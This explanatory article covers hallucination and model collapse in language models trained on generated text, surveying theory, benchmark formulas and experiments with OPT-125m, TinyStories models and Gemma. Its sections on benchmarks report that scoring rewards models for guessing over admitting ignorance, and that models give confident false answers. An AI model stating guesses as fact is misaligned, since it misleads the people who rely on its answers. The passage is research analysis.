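# Hallucination and model collapse in language models trained on generated text: evidence, detection and unlearning

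## What are hallucination, synthetic text and model collapse?

Hallucination and model collapse are two faults of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in the source the model was working from. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and eventually of all variety, in models trained repeatedly on text written by models. Such text is called synthetic text, and developers now use it as part of their training data. They produce some of it on purpose and collect some unknowingly from web pages. Some synthetic text is false, but it is fairly hard to measure whether training on it makes the next model state more falsehoods.

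### Why a model trained to imitate text states falsehoods

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it processes billions of sentences from books, Wikipedia and the web. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language. It can learn spelling from these examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from them because birthdays follow no pattern.

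Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation compares writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors, and uses the model to sort the pile: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then, they prove,

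error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

For a birthday, the term |V|/|E| is only 2/364, because there are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text at that threshold, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that can't sort right answers from wrong ones must therefore also make errors when it writes, and it can't sort them for birthdays that the training text never gives.

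An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing can approximate how many such facts there are. It uses the share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once, which approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

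The result applies only to pretrained models whose probabilities match their training text, and it does not apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Rarity also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though other writers mention a published book or article many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this to how neural networks store such information.

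The theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors, which is the important limitation for synthetic text. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to make hallucination worse ("garbage in, garbage out") but do not formally analyze how much worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. Under that theory, a false date on a generated web page would become a "fact" once the page joined the distribution. Testing whether synthetic text makes models less truthful therefore requires checking the models' statements against the world, or at least against a trusted source.

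After pretraining, developers correct the model with further examples and feedback, often to reduce hallucination. This stage is called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because benchmark scoring rewards guessing. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it answers "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

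Kalai and colleagues' clearest numbers come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to each question that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%, while its share of correct answers rose by less than six percentage points.

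That proves that a hallucination rate can nearly quadruple while the model's knowledge does not change. A rise in errors after training on synthetic text might therefore mean that the model has learned falsehoods, or only that it has become more likely to answer. It does not prove that leaderboards taught models to guess, and the argument about developers' incentives is plausible but untested.

### Where synthetic text comes from

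What a model can learn from synthetic text depends a good deal on how the text was generated. In the simplest case, someone gives a model the start of a passage and keeps whatever it writes next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) had OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, continue Wikipedia text in blocks of 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the result. Any facts in such text can come only from the opening words and what the model has already learned.

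Developers also train one model on the answers of another, often a stronger one, and call this distillation. GPT4All, a chatbot from 2023, was trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The student model can gain new knowledge from the teacher, but it can also inherit the teacher's mistakes and tendency to guess.

In rewriting, a model generates text from a source document. For example, if a town museum's web page says a bridge opened in 1931, the model might write a question about the opening year and the answer "1931". This is grounded synthetic text, meaning that the source document should support each claim. A person or a program can check the text against the source for errors, since the model may still write 1913 or add an architect the page never mentions.

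Synthetic text also enters training data unintentionally. People have been posting chatbot output since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that companies scraping the web for training text inevitably collect some of it. For example, if a chatbot writes a travel blog with an invented ferry timetable, a crawler may copy it along with the ferry company's real one and cannot easily distinguish the two. Yarin Gal, one of Shumailov's co-authors, told the magazine that people remove some of the false or senseless output before posting it. This removes only the errors that the person posting notices.

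Synthetic text is unverified if no person or program checked its claims before training. Free continuations and scraped pages are nearly always unverified, and a teacher model's answers often are too.

### Losing variety and stating falsehoods

Shumailov and colleagues defined model collapse as a process that runs over generations. In each generation, a model writes text and the next model trains on it. In early collapse, the model begins to lose the tails of the distribution, meaning rare material such as minor towns, unusual words and uncommon turns of phrase. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original text and often has very little variety. Chance alone can start this process, because a model that writes a finite amount of text will leave out some rare items, and a successor that learns only from that text cannot recover them. Gal stresses that collapse takes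 several steps, each dependent on the output of the step before, which makes it different from training on synthetic text once.

Researchers have also used the term in other senses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 publications and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. One defines collapse as the disappearance of rare data, and another as the point at which models begin to produce hallucinated data, meaning output that the original data do not support. A headline about "collapse" may therefore refer to a loss of variety, an increase in made-up content, or just a rise in average prediction error. "Knowledge collapse" is nearly as ambiguous. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes it as a narrowing of ideas, which does not necessarily involve false statements. In work on factual accuracy, it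 means that text becomes less accurate while staying fluent and well formatted.

Hallucination amplification is a rise in the hallucination rate from one model to the next, caused by training on the earlier model's text. Amplification and collapse can occur separately, as two hypothetical models show. When asked for a hundred short biographies of chemists, the first model writes forty about Marie Curie, thirty-five about Lavoisier and twenty-five about Mendeleev, in much the same sentences and with every date correct. When asked about anyone more obscure, it replies that it does not know. This model has collapsed badly but does not hallucinate. The second model writes about a hundred different chemists in a hundred different ways but gets a third of the birth years wrong. If its predecessor got a tenth wrong, and training on synthetic text caused the increase, hallucination has been amplified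 without collapse, and no measure of variety would detect it.

A real model can have both problems. If the first model answered questions about obscure chemists instead of declining, it would give wrong answers where it had lost the facts. Collapse could well cause hallucination in this way, but showing that would require a test of factual accuracy.

### How researchers count hallucinations

A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers, or of the claims in them, that are hallucinations. The first difficulty in measuring it is deciding how to count "I don't know" answers.

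*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, and also reports them as a share of the questions the model attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get fully right, including those it abstained on. The three formulas give the following results for the SimpleQA answers above.

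| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| questions attempted | 57% | 79% |
| questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

So on the same set of answers, o4-mini is either nearly four times as bad as GPT-5-mini or about 40% worse, depending on the formula. The last formula is also easy to misread as a share of all questions. In late 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which answered 39% of the questions correctly. The 81% applies to the remaining 61%, so the model answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

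Abstaining lowers a model's hallucination rate when the rate is calculated over all questions, including unanswered ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had the same share of acceptable answers, 38.80%, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67% because Llama abstained more. Replies counted as abstentions can still contain hallucinations. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about concepts that do not exist, includes a hand check of 64 such replies, and 17.2% of them contained hallucinated information, typically about a related concept.

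Hallucinations in longer answers can be counted by answer or by claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied systems that look up legal passages and then answer from them. On questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law, GPT-5 combined with a keyword search hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers. These figures are consistent because an answer contained 17.9 claims on average, and if errors fell at random, a 1.5% chance per claim would put at least one error in about 24% of answers of that length. Counting by answer therefore penalises long answers, while counting by claim can favour a model that says little and sticks to safe claims. *HalluHard* (2026) addresses the second problem by checking a fixed number of randomly chosen claims from each response.

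It also matters what counts as a hallucination in the first place. Das and colleagues first counted every claim that the reference material did not support, and then only the claims that it contradicted. GPT-5 with a different search method went from 36.2% of GDPR answers on the loose count, second worst of eight systems, to 5.3% on the strict count, the best of all. (Some of their strict figures come out higher than the loose ones, which should be impossible if the strict count simply picked out a subset, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

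The rate of package hallucinations, in which a model recommends a software package that does not exist, also depends on whether it is calculated per package mentioned or per reply. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports both. Refusals lower the per-reply rate but do not affect the per-package rate, and the share of refusals ranged from 1.27% to 31.51% across models.

Reported figures vary even when the test and formula are the same. OpenAI reported 26% errors and 52% abstentions on SimpleQA for gpt-5-thinking-mini, while the later paper reports 20.8% and 63.2% for what appears to be the same model. A rate of 10% in one study and 30% in another may therefore describe much the same behaviour. A reliable comparison comes from a single study that uses the same questions and formula before and after training on synthetic text and lists abstentions separately.

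### From one question to several

To judge whether synthetic text makes models less truthful, we first need to know whether and how training on a model's output could remove true facts or add false ones. If it can, the next questions are whether factual errors accumulate in experiments that train each model on the previous one's output for several generations, and whether a single round of training on checked or grounded text might instead reduce them. Because these experiments differ from conditions on the web, whether the generated pages already online have harmed widely used models is a separate question.

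Any damage would be easy to miss in a model that still sounds fluent, so detection is a separate problem, and developers have a reason to screen text before training. If a model has already learned falsehoods, developers can try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces given content, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have tried this on hallucinations, in one case by deliberately causing a small collapse to stop a model from making up software packages. It is less clear whether unlearning has worked in a deployed system, and whether the falsehoods return later.

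## How can training on generated text lose true facts and add false ones?

Text written by a model can leave out true facts, so that the next model trained on it never learns them. It can also contain false ones, which the next model may pick up. The theory of model collapse deals mainly with the omissions.

### How facts drop out

Shumailov and colleagues trace the loss to three sources of error, which compound over generations of models. The main one is finite sampling, because a limited amount of text can omit rare items by chance. This error would disappear with an infinite sample.

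A neural network of finite size can't represent every distribution exactly, even with unlimited data, so it may give some probability to things that never occur, or none to things that do. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data that form two. If ferry fares cluster around €5 and €15, a single bell curve peaks at €10, a fare nobody charges. The remaining source of error is the training procedure, which may settle on poor values for the model's internal numbers even if the network is large enough and the data are plentiful.

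Sampling error is the easiest cause of loss to calculate. Suppose the opening year of a small-town bridge appears once in every 1,000 statements, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 statements, each has a 0.999 chance of being about something else, so the probability that none of them gives the year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a fact that appears ten times in 1,000 statements, the probability is about 1 in 23,000, so the losses fall almost entirely on rare facts.

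The risk grows if each model learns only from its predecessor's 1,000 statements, because later models cannot recover the bridge once it has vanished. It has about a 53% chance of vanishing within two generations, 73% within five and 84% within ten.

When asked about the bridge, a model that has lost the date may still give a plausible but false year. How often this happens depends on how readily the model declines to answer, which the sampling theory does not cover.

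Sampling error does not depend on whether a statement is true. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) analyse a simple model that reproduces the frequencies in its last sample. Chance moves each item's frequency up or down, but the average change is zero. If the loop runs long enough, a single item makes up the whole output, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original share. If the bridge's correct date and a false date each start with a share of 1 in 1,000, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming the only thing the model writes.

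Sampling alone therefore leaves the expected share of false statements unchanged, even as variety disappears. The share can rise only if the models also make new errors or answer questions about facts they have lost.

### The OPT-125m experiment

To see whether real language models behave this way, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of text. They then had the model write continuations of the articles, creating a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

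They measured the damage by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on held-out real Wikipedia text. A score of 34 means the model is roughly as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on no original articles. The paper gives the drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These figures are more likely to be increases in perplexity than scores, since the starting model already scored 34 and the graphed results run from 35 to 60. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues describe the damage as minor, and the graphed results run only from 32 to 42. This version also used ten passes over the data instead of five,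 so the retained articles aren't the only difference between the two. Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

Later models wrote more text that the first model would have been very likely to produce, which is the expected loss of variety. But they also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues attribute this unlikely text to errors that build up from one generation to the next.

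In the paper's one printed example, the models continue a passage about medieval church towers. The model fine-tuned on real articles describes an "18th-century" church in Guernsey as dating from the late 19th century. The ninth-generation model lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. So the first model hallucinated before it was trained on any synthetic text, and the last one wrote text that was both repetitive and false. One passage can't establish a trend in false statements, and neither can perplexity, because a model can predict Wikipedia's wording badly without stating more falsehoods. Other experiments have measured the accuracy of answers directly.

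The sampling method probably made the narrowing worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and so favours common phrases. To check whether repetition explained the result, they penalised repeated phrases. The models then produced less suitable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

### One experiment, several meanings of collapse

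Whether the OPT-125m models collapsed depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues examined an earlier version of the experiment, in which perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this counts as collapse only if the word means that models begin to produce material with no basis in the original data, and not if it means that error grows without limit, rare material disappears, or distinct kinds of content blur together.

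Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the spread shrinks to zero and the distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into its parts and show that it grows because the average wanders randomly away from the true value, not because the spread shrinks. In terms of facts, a shrinking spread is like a model that can name only one date, while a wandering average is like a model whose dates have drifted from the correct ones.

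In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. A second team, looking at the same graph, said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Both teams were correct under their own definitions, but a doubled error may be serious for a developer even if it never gets worse.

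Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular prediction that future models will become useless is based on unrealistic experiments, mainly because these assume that developers delete all earlier data after each generation. They do take the loss of rare material seriously, and they say that companies such as Google and Perplexity could be harmed especially badly if their search models trained on hallucinated facts.

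### Replacing the old data or keeping it

The assumption that old data is deleted matters a great deal. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training successive models on generated data. One replaces the old data with each new synthetic dataset, while the other adds each new dataset to the original data and everything generated since.

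Researchers trained small language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size for the next model. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting stories held back from training. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model wrote the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Predictions stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones instead. Replacement did damage faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, a setting that favours the most probable tokens.

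The accumulating models also had more text to train on, which might have explained their advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore trained models on a dataset that grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories must have accounted for part of the advantage.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data and then generates new data from the fitted line, with some random noise. The expected squared error after n generations is

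replace: c × n

accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

After ten generations, the error is 10c if the data are replaced and 1.55c if they accumulate, where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of examples per generation. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fitted line a tenth as far as it would under replacement and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The growth under replacement fits an older statistical result, recounted in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that an estimate from one round of synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data.

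Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast in larger models. They fine-tuned three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. The models collapsed when new examples replaced the old ones, but not when the examples accumulated. They also repeated the bell-curve experiment with accumulation and proved that the variance no longer shrinks to zero. By their formula, it settles at about 84% of its original value with ten samples per generation and at 98% with a hundred.

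Accumulation may be unrealistic too, because it requires ever more computing power. Kazdan and colleagues therefore let the pool of data grow but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. If each generation adds as much text as the original dataset contained, then once the pool holds ten datasets, the original makes up a tenth of the pool and about a tenth of each sample. Errors were higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and they usually levelled off. Ott (2025) similarly proves in *Context Collapse* that models that fit a straight line or a bell curve collapse unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in use.

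These results suggest that runaway collapse is unlikely as long as developers keep their old data, but they are weaker evidence about hallucination. The "real" data in the first experiment, TinyStories, was itself synthetic, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its stories contain hardly any facts that a model could get wrong. The Gemma 2 experiment measured how well the models predicted the original answers, not whether their own answers were true.

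### How much real text is enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this optimism. They prove that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They study regression, in which a model learns to predict a number, and they assume that real and synthetic data follow different rules. The model's error then has a third part besides the two usual ones, which come from oversimplifying and from noise. When data are abundant, this extra part is roughly

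ζ ≈ α² × (the mismatch between the real and synthetic rules),

where α is the synthetic fraction. Suppose the true slope of a line is 10 and the synthetic data have a slope of 12. If half the data are synthetic, the fitted slope is 11. If 1% are synthetic, it is 10.02. More data in the same proportions will pin the slope down more precisely, but at the wrong value.

"Strong" therefore means that the error persists, whether it is large or small. In this example, the squared error with 1% synthetic data is one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would cause, and with 50% it is a quarter.

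The two theories also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the straight-line loop that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse, a larger dataset produces a better model, which writes better synthetic data, so the mismatch shrinks. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch fixed, which better describes a falsehood that generators keep repeating however much data they have.

However, a regression model has to average conflicting data, while a language model can assign each answer its own probability. If 99 pages give the bridge's opening year as 1931 and one gives 1913, the model may assign 1913 a probability of about 1%, and it will still answer 1931 if it always picks the most probable year. So the theorem doesn't mean that 1% of false text must make a model's answers worse.

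Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. In their theory, this can reverse once the model's size passes the number of training examples, though a larger size still doesn't prevent the harm entirely. They support the theory with image experiments and with GPT-2 models trained on simple stories.

In several other theories, the outcome also depends on the proportions of real and synthetic data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical model of language, that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that staying close to the original distribution requires choosing carefully how much synthetic text to add. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the safe fraction of synthetic data has an upper limit that varies by task. *Preventing Model Collapse*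 (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data above which repeated training stays within a bounded distance of a stable point. Kazdan and colleagues add that the amount of real data also matters, because a little synthetic data can improve prediction when real data is scarce, but any amount makes prediction worse when real data is ample.

*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026), a Tom's Guide article from June 2026, reported the much more hopeful result that even tiny amounts of human data might stop AI from degrading itself. The underlying study is by Jangjoo and colleagues, and a later version appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026. They study exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. At each retraining, the model generates M data points, adds m points from an outside source, and adopts the parameters that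 make all these points most probable. The model collapses when m = 0 but may not collapse when m = 1, however large M is.

One of their simulations used a model of ten switches, each either up or down. At every retraining, the model received 50 of its own samples and one from outside, and it had not collapsed after 10 million retrainings. In the long run, the model's parameters θ wander around with a probability proportional to

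exp(−2m × KL),

where KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from those of the outside source. M doesn't appear in the formula at all, which explains the surprising headline.

One outside point can keep the model from getting stuck, but the same formula shows that the model needs many more to stay accurate. With m = 1, a model at a KL divergence of 1 from the truth still has about a seventh of the weight of a perfect model, while with m = 100 its weight is practically zero. The model also needs the outside point at every retraining.

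King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) suggests that work by Jangjoo and colleagues could prevent a rise in hallucinations. The study doesn't measure hallucinations, and the researchers still hope to test its principles on larger neural networks. They warn that large networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes. They also found that mild initial assumptions about the parameters prevented collapse in the switch model, but only outside data prevented it in a model of random counts.

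### How falsehoods get in

Keeping human text in the training data protects facts that synthetic text leaves out, but it doesn't remove the falsehoods that synthetic text contains. These spread most directly through copying. If an earlier model wrongly wrote that a bridge opened in 1913, training on its text makes 1913 a more likely answer. The effect should be greatest for obscure subjects, because few other pages give the correct date.

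Even true synthetic text can encourage hallucination if its facts are new to the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model on a stronger model's correct answers about minor composers' birthdays. If the small model didn't learn these birthdays in pretraining, it may mainly learn to answer such questions with a date, and then make up dates for other composers whose birthdays it never learned.

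In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions without consulting documents, and varied the share of examples whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned the new facts. Because the model learns these facts late, stopping the training early should limit this increase.

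That result fits the guessing explanation, but the model might also be forgetting old facts as it stores new ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a mathematical "forgetting law", which points to forgetting. Counting abstentions would help distinguish the two. A model that has only learned to guess will decline fewer questions but should still correctly answer the ones it used to get right, while a model that has forgotten will get some of those wrong.

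A student model can also copy its teacher's confident wording without learning the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose a bridge's opening year has a probability of 40% of being 1931 and 35% of being 1913, according to the teacher, and the teacher writes "The bridge opened in 1931". The student is then trained on a sentence worded just as it would be if the teacher had given 1931 a probability near 100%. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities could train the student on those instead, but scraped text doesn't include them.

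Filtering the teacher's answers can make this worse. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions. If, hypothetically, a developer used its replies as training data but removed every "I don't know" as unhelpful, 57% of the remaining answers would be false and none would show the student how to decline. The student could then learn to guess, even though its teacher usually declined. If the developer kept the "I don't know" replies, the student might learn to decline some questions too.

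Repetition can also make a falsehood look well supported. Ordinary pretraining doesn't check whether pages that agree all go back to one source, so each page with the same wrong date pushes the model towards that date. If three pages from the town museum give the correct date, 1931, and twelve generated pages give 1913, a model that matches its training text will give 1913 a probability of 80%. Repetition helps models get country capitals right only because the repeated statements are true. Generated text makes it easy to repeat a false one, and removing exact copies won't help much if each page words the claim differently.

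### A simple recursion for the error rate

A short equation shows how copied and new errors could add up. It is an illustration, not a finding, and its numbers are invented:

e(t+1) = (1 − α)h + α·e(t) + δ

Here e(t) is the share of false claims in the text that generation t writes, h is the share in human text, and α is the synthetic fraction. The next model reproduces the errors in both kinds of text, and δ stands for the errors it adds itself. If α is less than 1, the error rate settles at

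h + δ/(1 − α).

If 2% of the claims in human text are false and each generation of models adds 3 percentage points to the error rate, a first model trained only on human text has an error rate of 5%.

| Synthetic fraction α | Error rate after 10 more generations | Error rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 32% |
| 1 | 35% | no fixed point |

At α = 0.5, human text makes up half of the training data, so half of the inherited errors disappear in each generation. At α = 0.9, only a tenth disappear, so many more errors build up before the number removed matches the number added. At α = 1, there is no human text to dilute the errors, and the error rate rises by 3 points each generation.

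Checking the synthetic text can greatly reduce the long-run rate of false claims. If a check removes 80% of the false claims in that text before each round of training, the rate at α = 0.9 falls from 32% to about 3.9%, ignoring the slight change in proportions when claims are removed. That is lower than the 5% for a model trained only on human text, because the human text in this example is unchecked.

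The 3.9% depends on the check catching 80% of all false claims in every generation, including those it missed before. A real check may miss the same errors each time. If it always catches 80% of new errors but never catches the other 20%, the missed errors accumulate, and the long-run rate is about 9%.

The equation also assumes that models repeat false claims as often as they appear in the training text. Human text may contradict some of these claims, as the museum's pages do for the bridge. If the next model repeated only 80% of synthetic errors, the long-run rate at α = 0.9, without any check, would be about 11% instead of 32%. Repetition could instead raise the rate by making a false claim more common in the model's answers than in its training text.

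The most doubtful assumption is that δ stays constant. Part of δ comes from lost facts. If 8% of the questions people ask concern facts as rare as the bridge's date, and a model loses 37% of those facts and answers wrongly each time, that alone adds 3 points. Retained human text would restore many of the lost dates, so δ should be smaller when α is small. δ also can't stay constant at high error rates, because fewer true claims are left to become false. With the numbers above, the formula gives error rates above 100% once α passes about 0.97. If the 3% applies only to claims that are still true, the long-run error rate at α = 0.9 is 25%.

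δ can also be negative, for instance if post-training teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. With δ at minus half a percentage point and α at 0.5, the error rate would settle at 1%, half the rate in the human text.

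## Do models trained repeatedly on their own text get facts wrong more often?

Small models usually get more answers wrong after several generations of training on generated text, especially if that text replaces human writing. The cause is harder to establish, because a model trained repeatedly on one narrow kind of text can forget things even if people wrote that text. Whether the wrong answers are hallucinations is also harder to establish, because a wrong answer can be gibberish instead of a plausible falsehood.

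### Three stages in a small Gemma model

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the question most directly in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*. They used Gemma 3 1B IT, a one-billion-parameter Google model already trained to follow instructions. Their training text was 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2, the Wikipedia collection used in the OPT-125m experiment. In each generation, the current model wrote 64-token continuations for some of the passages, and the rest stayed unchanged. The next model then trained on the mixture for half a pass through the data. They compared mixtures that were 25%, 50% and 100% synthetic, and followed some models for 15 generations.

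They tested the models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using 100 questions from each of five subjects: global facts, world religions, high-school geography, high-school US history and high-school world history. Random guessing would score about 25%.

Keisha and colleagues divide the decline into three stages. In stage A, the model answers accurately and follows instructions. In stage B, which they call knowledge collapse, it still gives short, well-formed answers, but more of them are wrong. In stage C, it stops following instructions, its accuracy drops to 28% or less, and its text becomes incoherent. When 25% of the training data was synthetic, stage B began only in the later generations, and at 50% it began around the middle of the run. At 100%, it began early and stage C soon followed.

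One of their examples is a question about Spanish motives in America, with a passage about Hernando Cortés. The original model chose the correct answer, "Expanding territories under Spanish control", with a probability of 0.999. In the 25% run, the fourth generation was still right, but the sixth answered "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936. In the 50% run, the model gave that wrong answer by the fourth generation. In the 100% run, the fourth generation produced a fragment about "a brutal and brutal spectacle", and by the tenth the output included long strings of gibberish.

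Only stage B looks like hallucination. Stage C produces gibberish that nobody would mistake for an answer, but it lowers the accuracy score as much as a confident falsehood does. The fall in accuracy in the 100% run is therefore a poor measure of the hallucination rate, which may even have dropped once the model stopped making sense.

### How far to trust the result

The synthetic fractions are in some doubt because Keisha and colleagues define α inconsistently. In the main text, α is the generated share of the training text, but in one appendix it is the share kept as real text. Under the appendix's definition, the "25% synthetic" run was 75% synthetic and the "100% synthetic" run contained no synthetic text. That appendix is probably wrong, because another appendix agrees with the main text and the model in the 100% run ended up repeating "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms",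 as one would expect from a model trained only on its own output.

In the Cortés example, generation 0 is supposed to be the same untouched model in every run, but in the 100% column it already gives the wrong answer, with a probability of 0.907. Either "generation 0" means something different in that column or the table contains a mistake.

The questions also test more than memory. Keisha and colleagues removed the letters A to D to isolate factual recall, but they left the four possible answers in the question, so the model only has to recognise the right one. Some questions, like the one about Cortés, include a passage to read, so a lower score could mean that the model reads less well. And since the model gets no credit for declining to answer, the score can't be used to tell whether it has lost a fact or never knew it but would once have said so.

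With 100 questions per subject, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. A test of this size can show a model's accuracy falling towards chance, but it cannot rank two models whose scores differ by only a few questions.

The most serious gap is that no run used only human text. Each generation involved about 1,000 updates on fragments of Wikipedia that contain no questions or instructions, which could easily weaken a model's ability to answer questions even if people had written every word. The three runs got the same amount of training and the ones with more synthetic text declined sooner, so the synthetic text must have done some of the damage, but how much is unknown.

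### The same model, asked differently

Keisha and colleagues also compared three ways of asking the US history questions, at a synthetic fraction of 50%. Few-shot prompts, which put several solved questions before the real one, failed by about generation 6 and averaged 41% accuracy over the ten generations. Zero-shot prompts, which use lettered options and no solved questions, failed at about generation 7 and averaged 58%. Prompts that asked for a short answer lasted until about generation 8 and averaged 72%.

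They suggest that the solved questions give a degraded model more surface patterns to copy. Prompt length might explain it just as well. A few-shot prompt with several history questions is far longer than the 64-token passages the models trained on, and the models may have become worse at handling long prompts.

Either way, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another must still have some of the knowledge. Answers to a question about Buddhist art in another of their runs also show this. The model first said correctly that mudras are hand gestures. It called them religious clothing in generation 2, was right again from generation 4 to generation 8, and was back to religious clothing by generation 10. In generation 2 it still had the fact but was less likely to produce it. This probably explains some of what looks like lost knowledge in these experiments.

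The statistics for the prompt comparison contain an error. The table lists an F value, which compares the differences between prompt formats with random variation, of 89, but its sums of squares imply about 446. The corrected value would make the effect of prompt format stronger, but the error is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### Training on text about the exam topic

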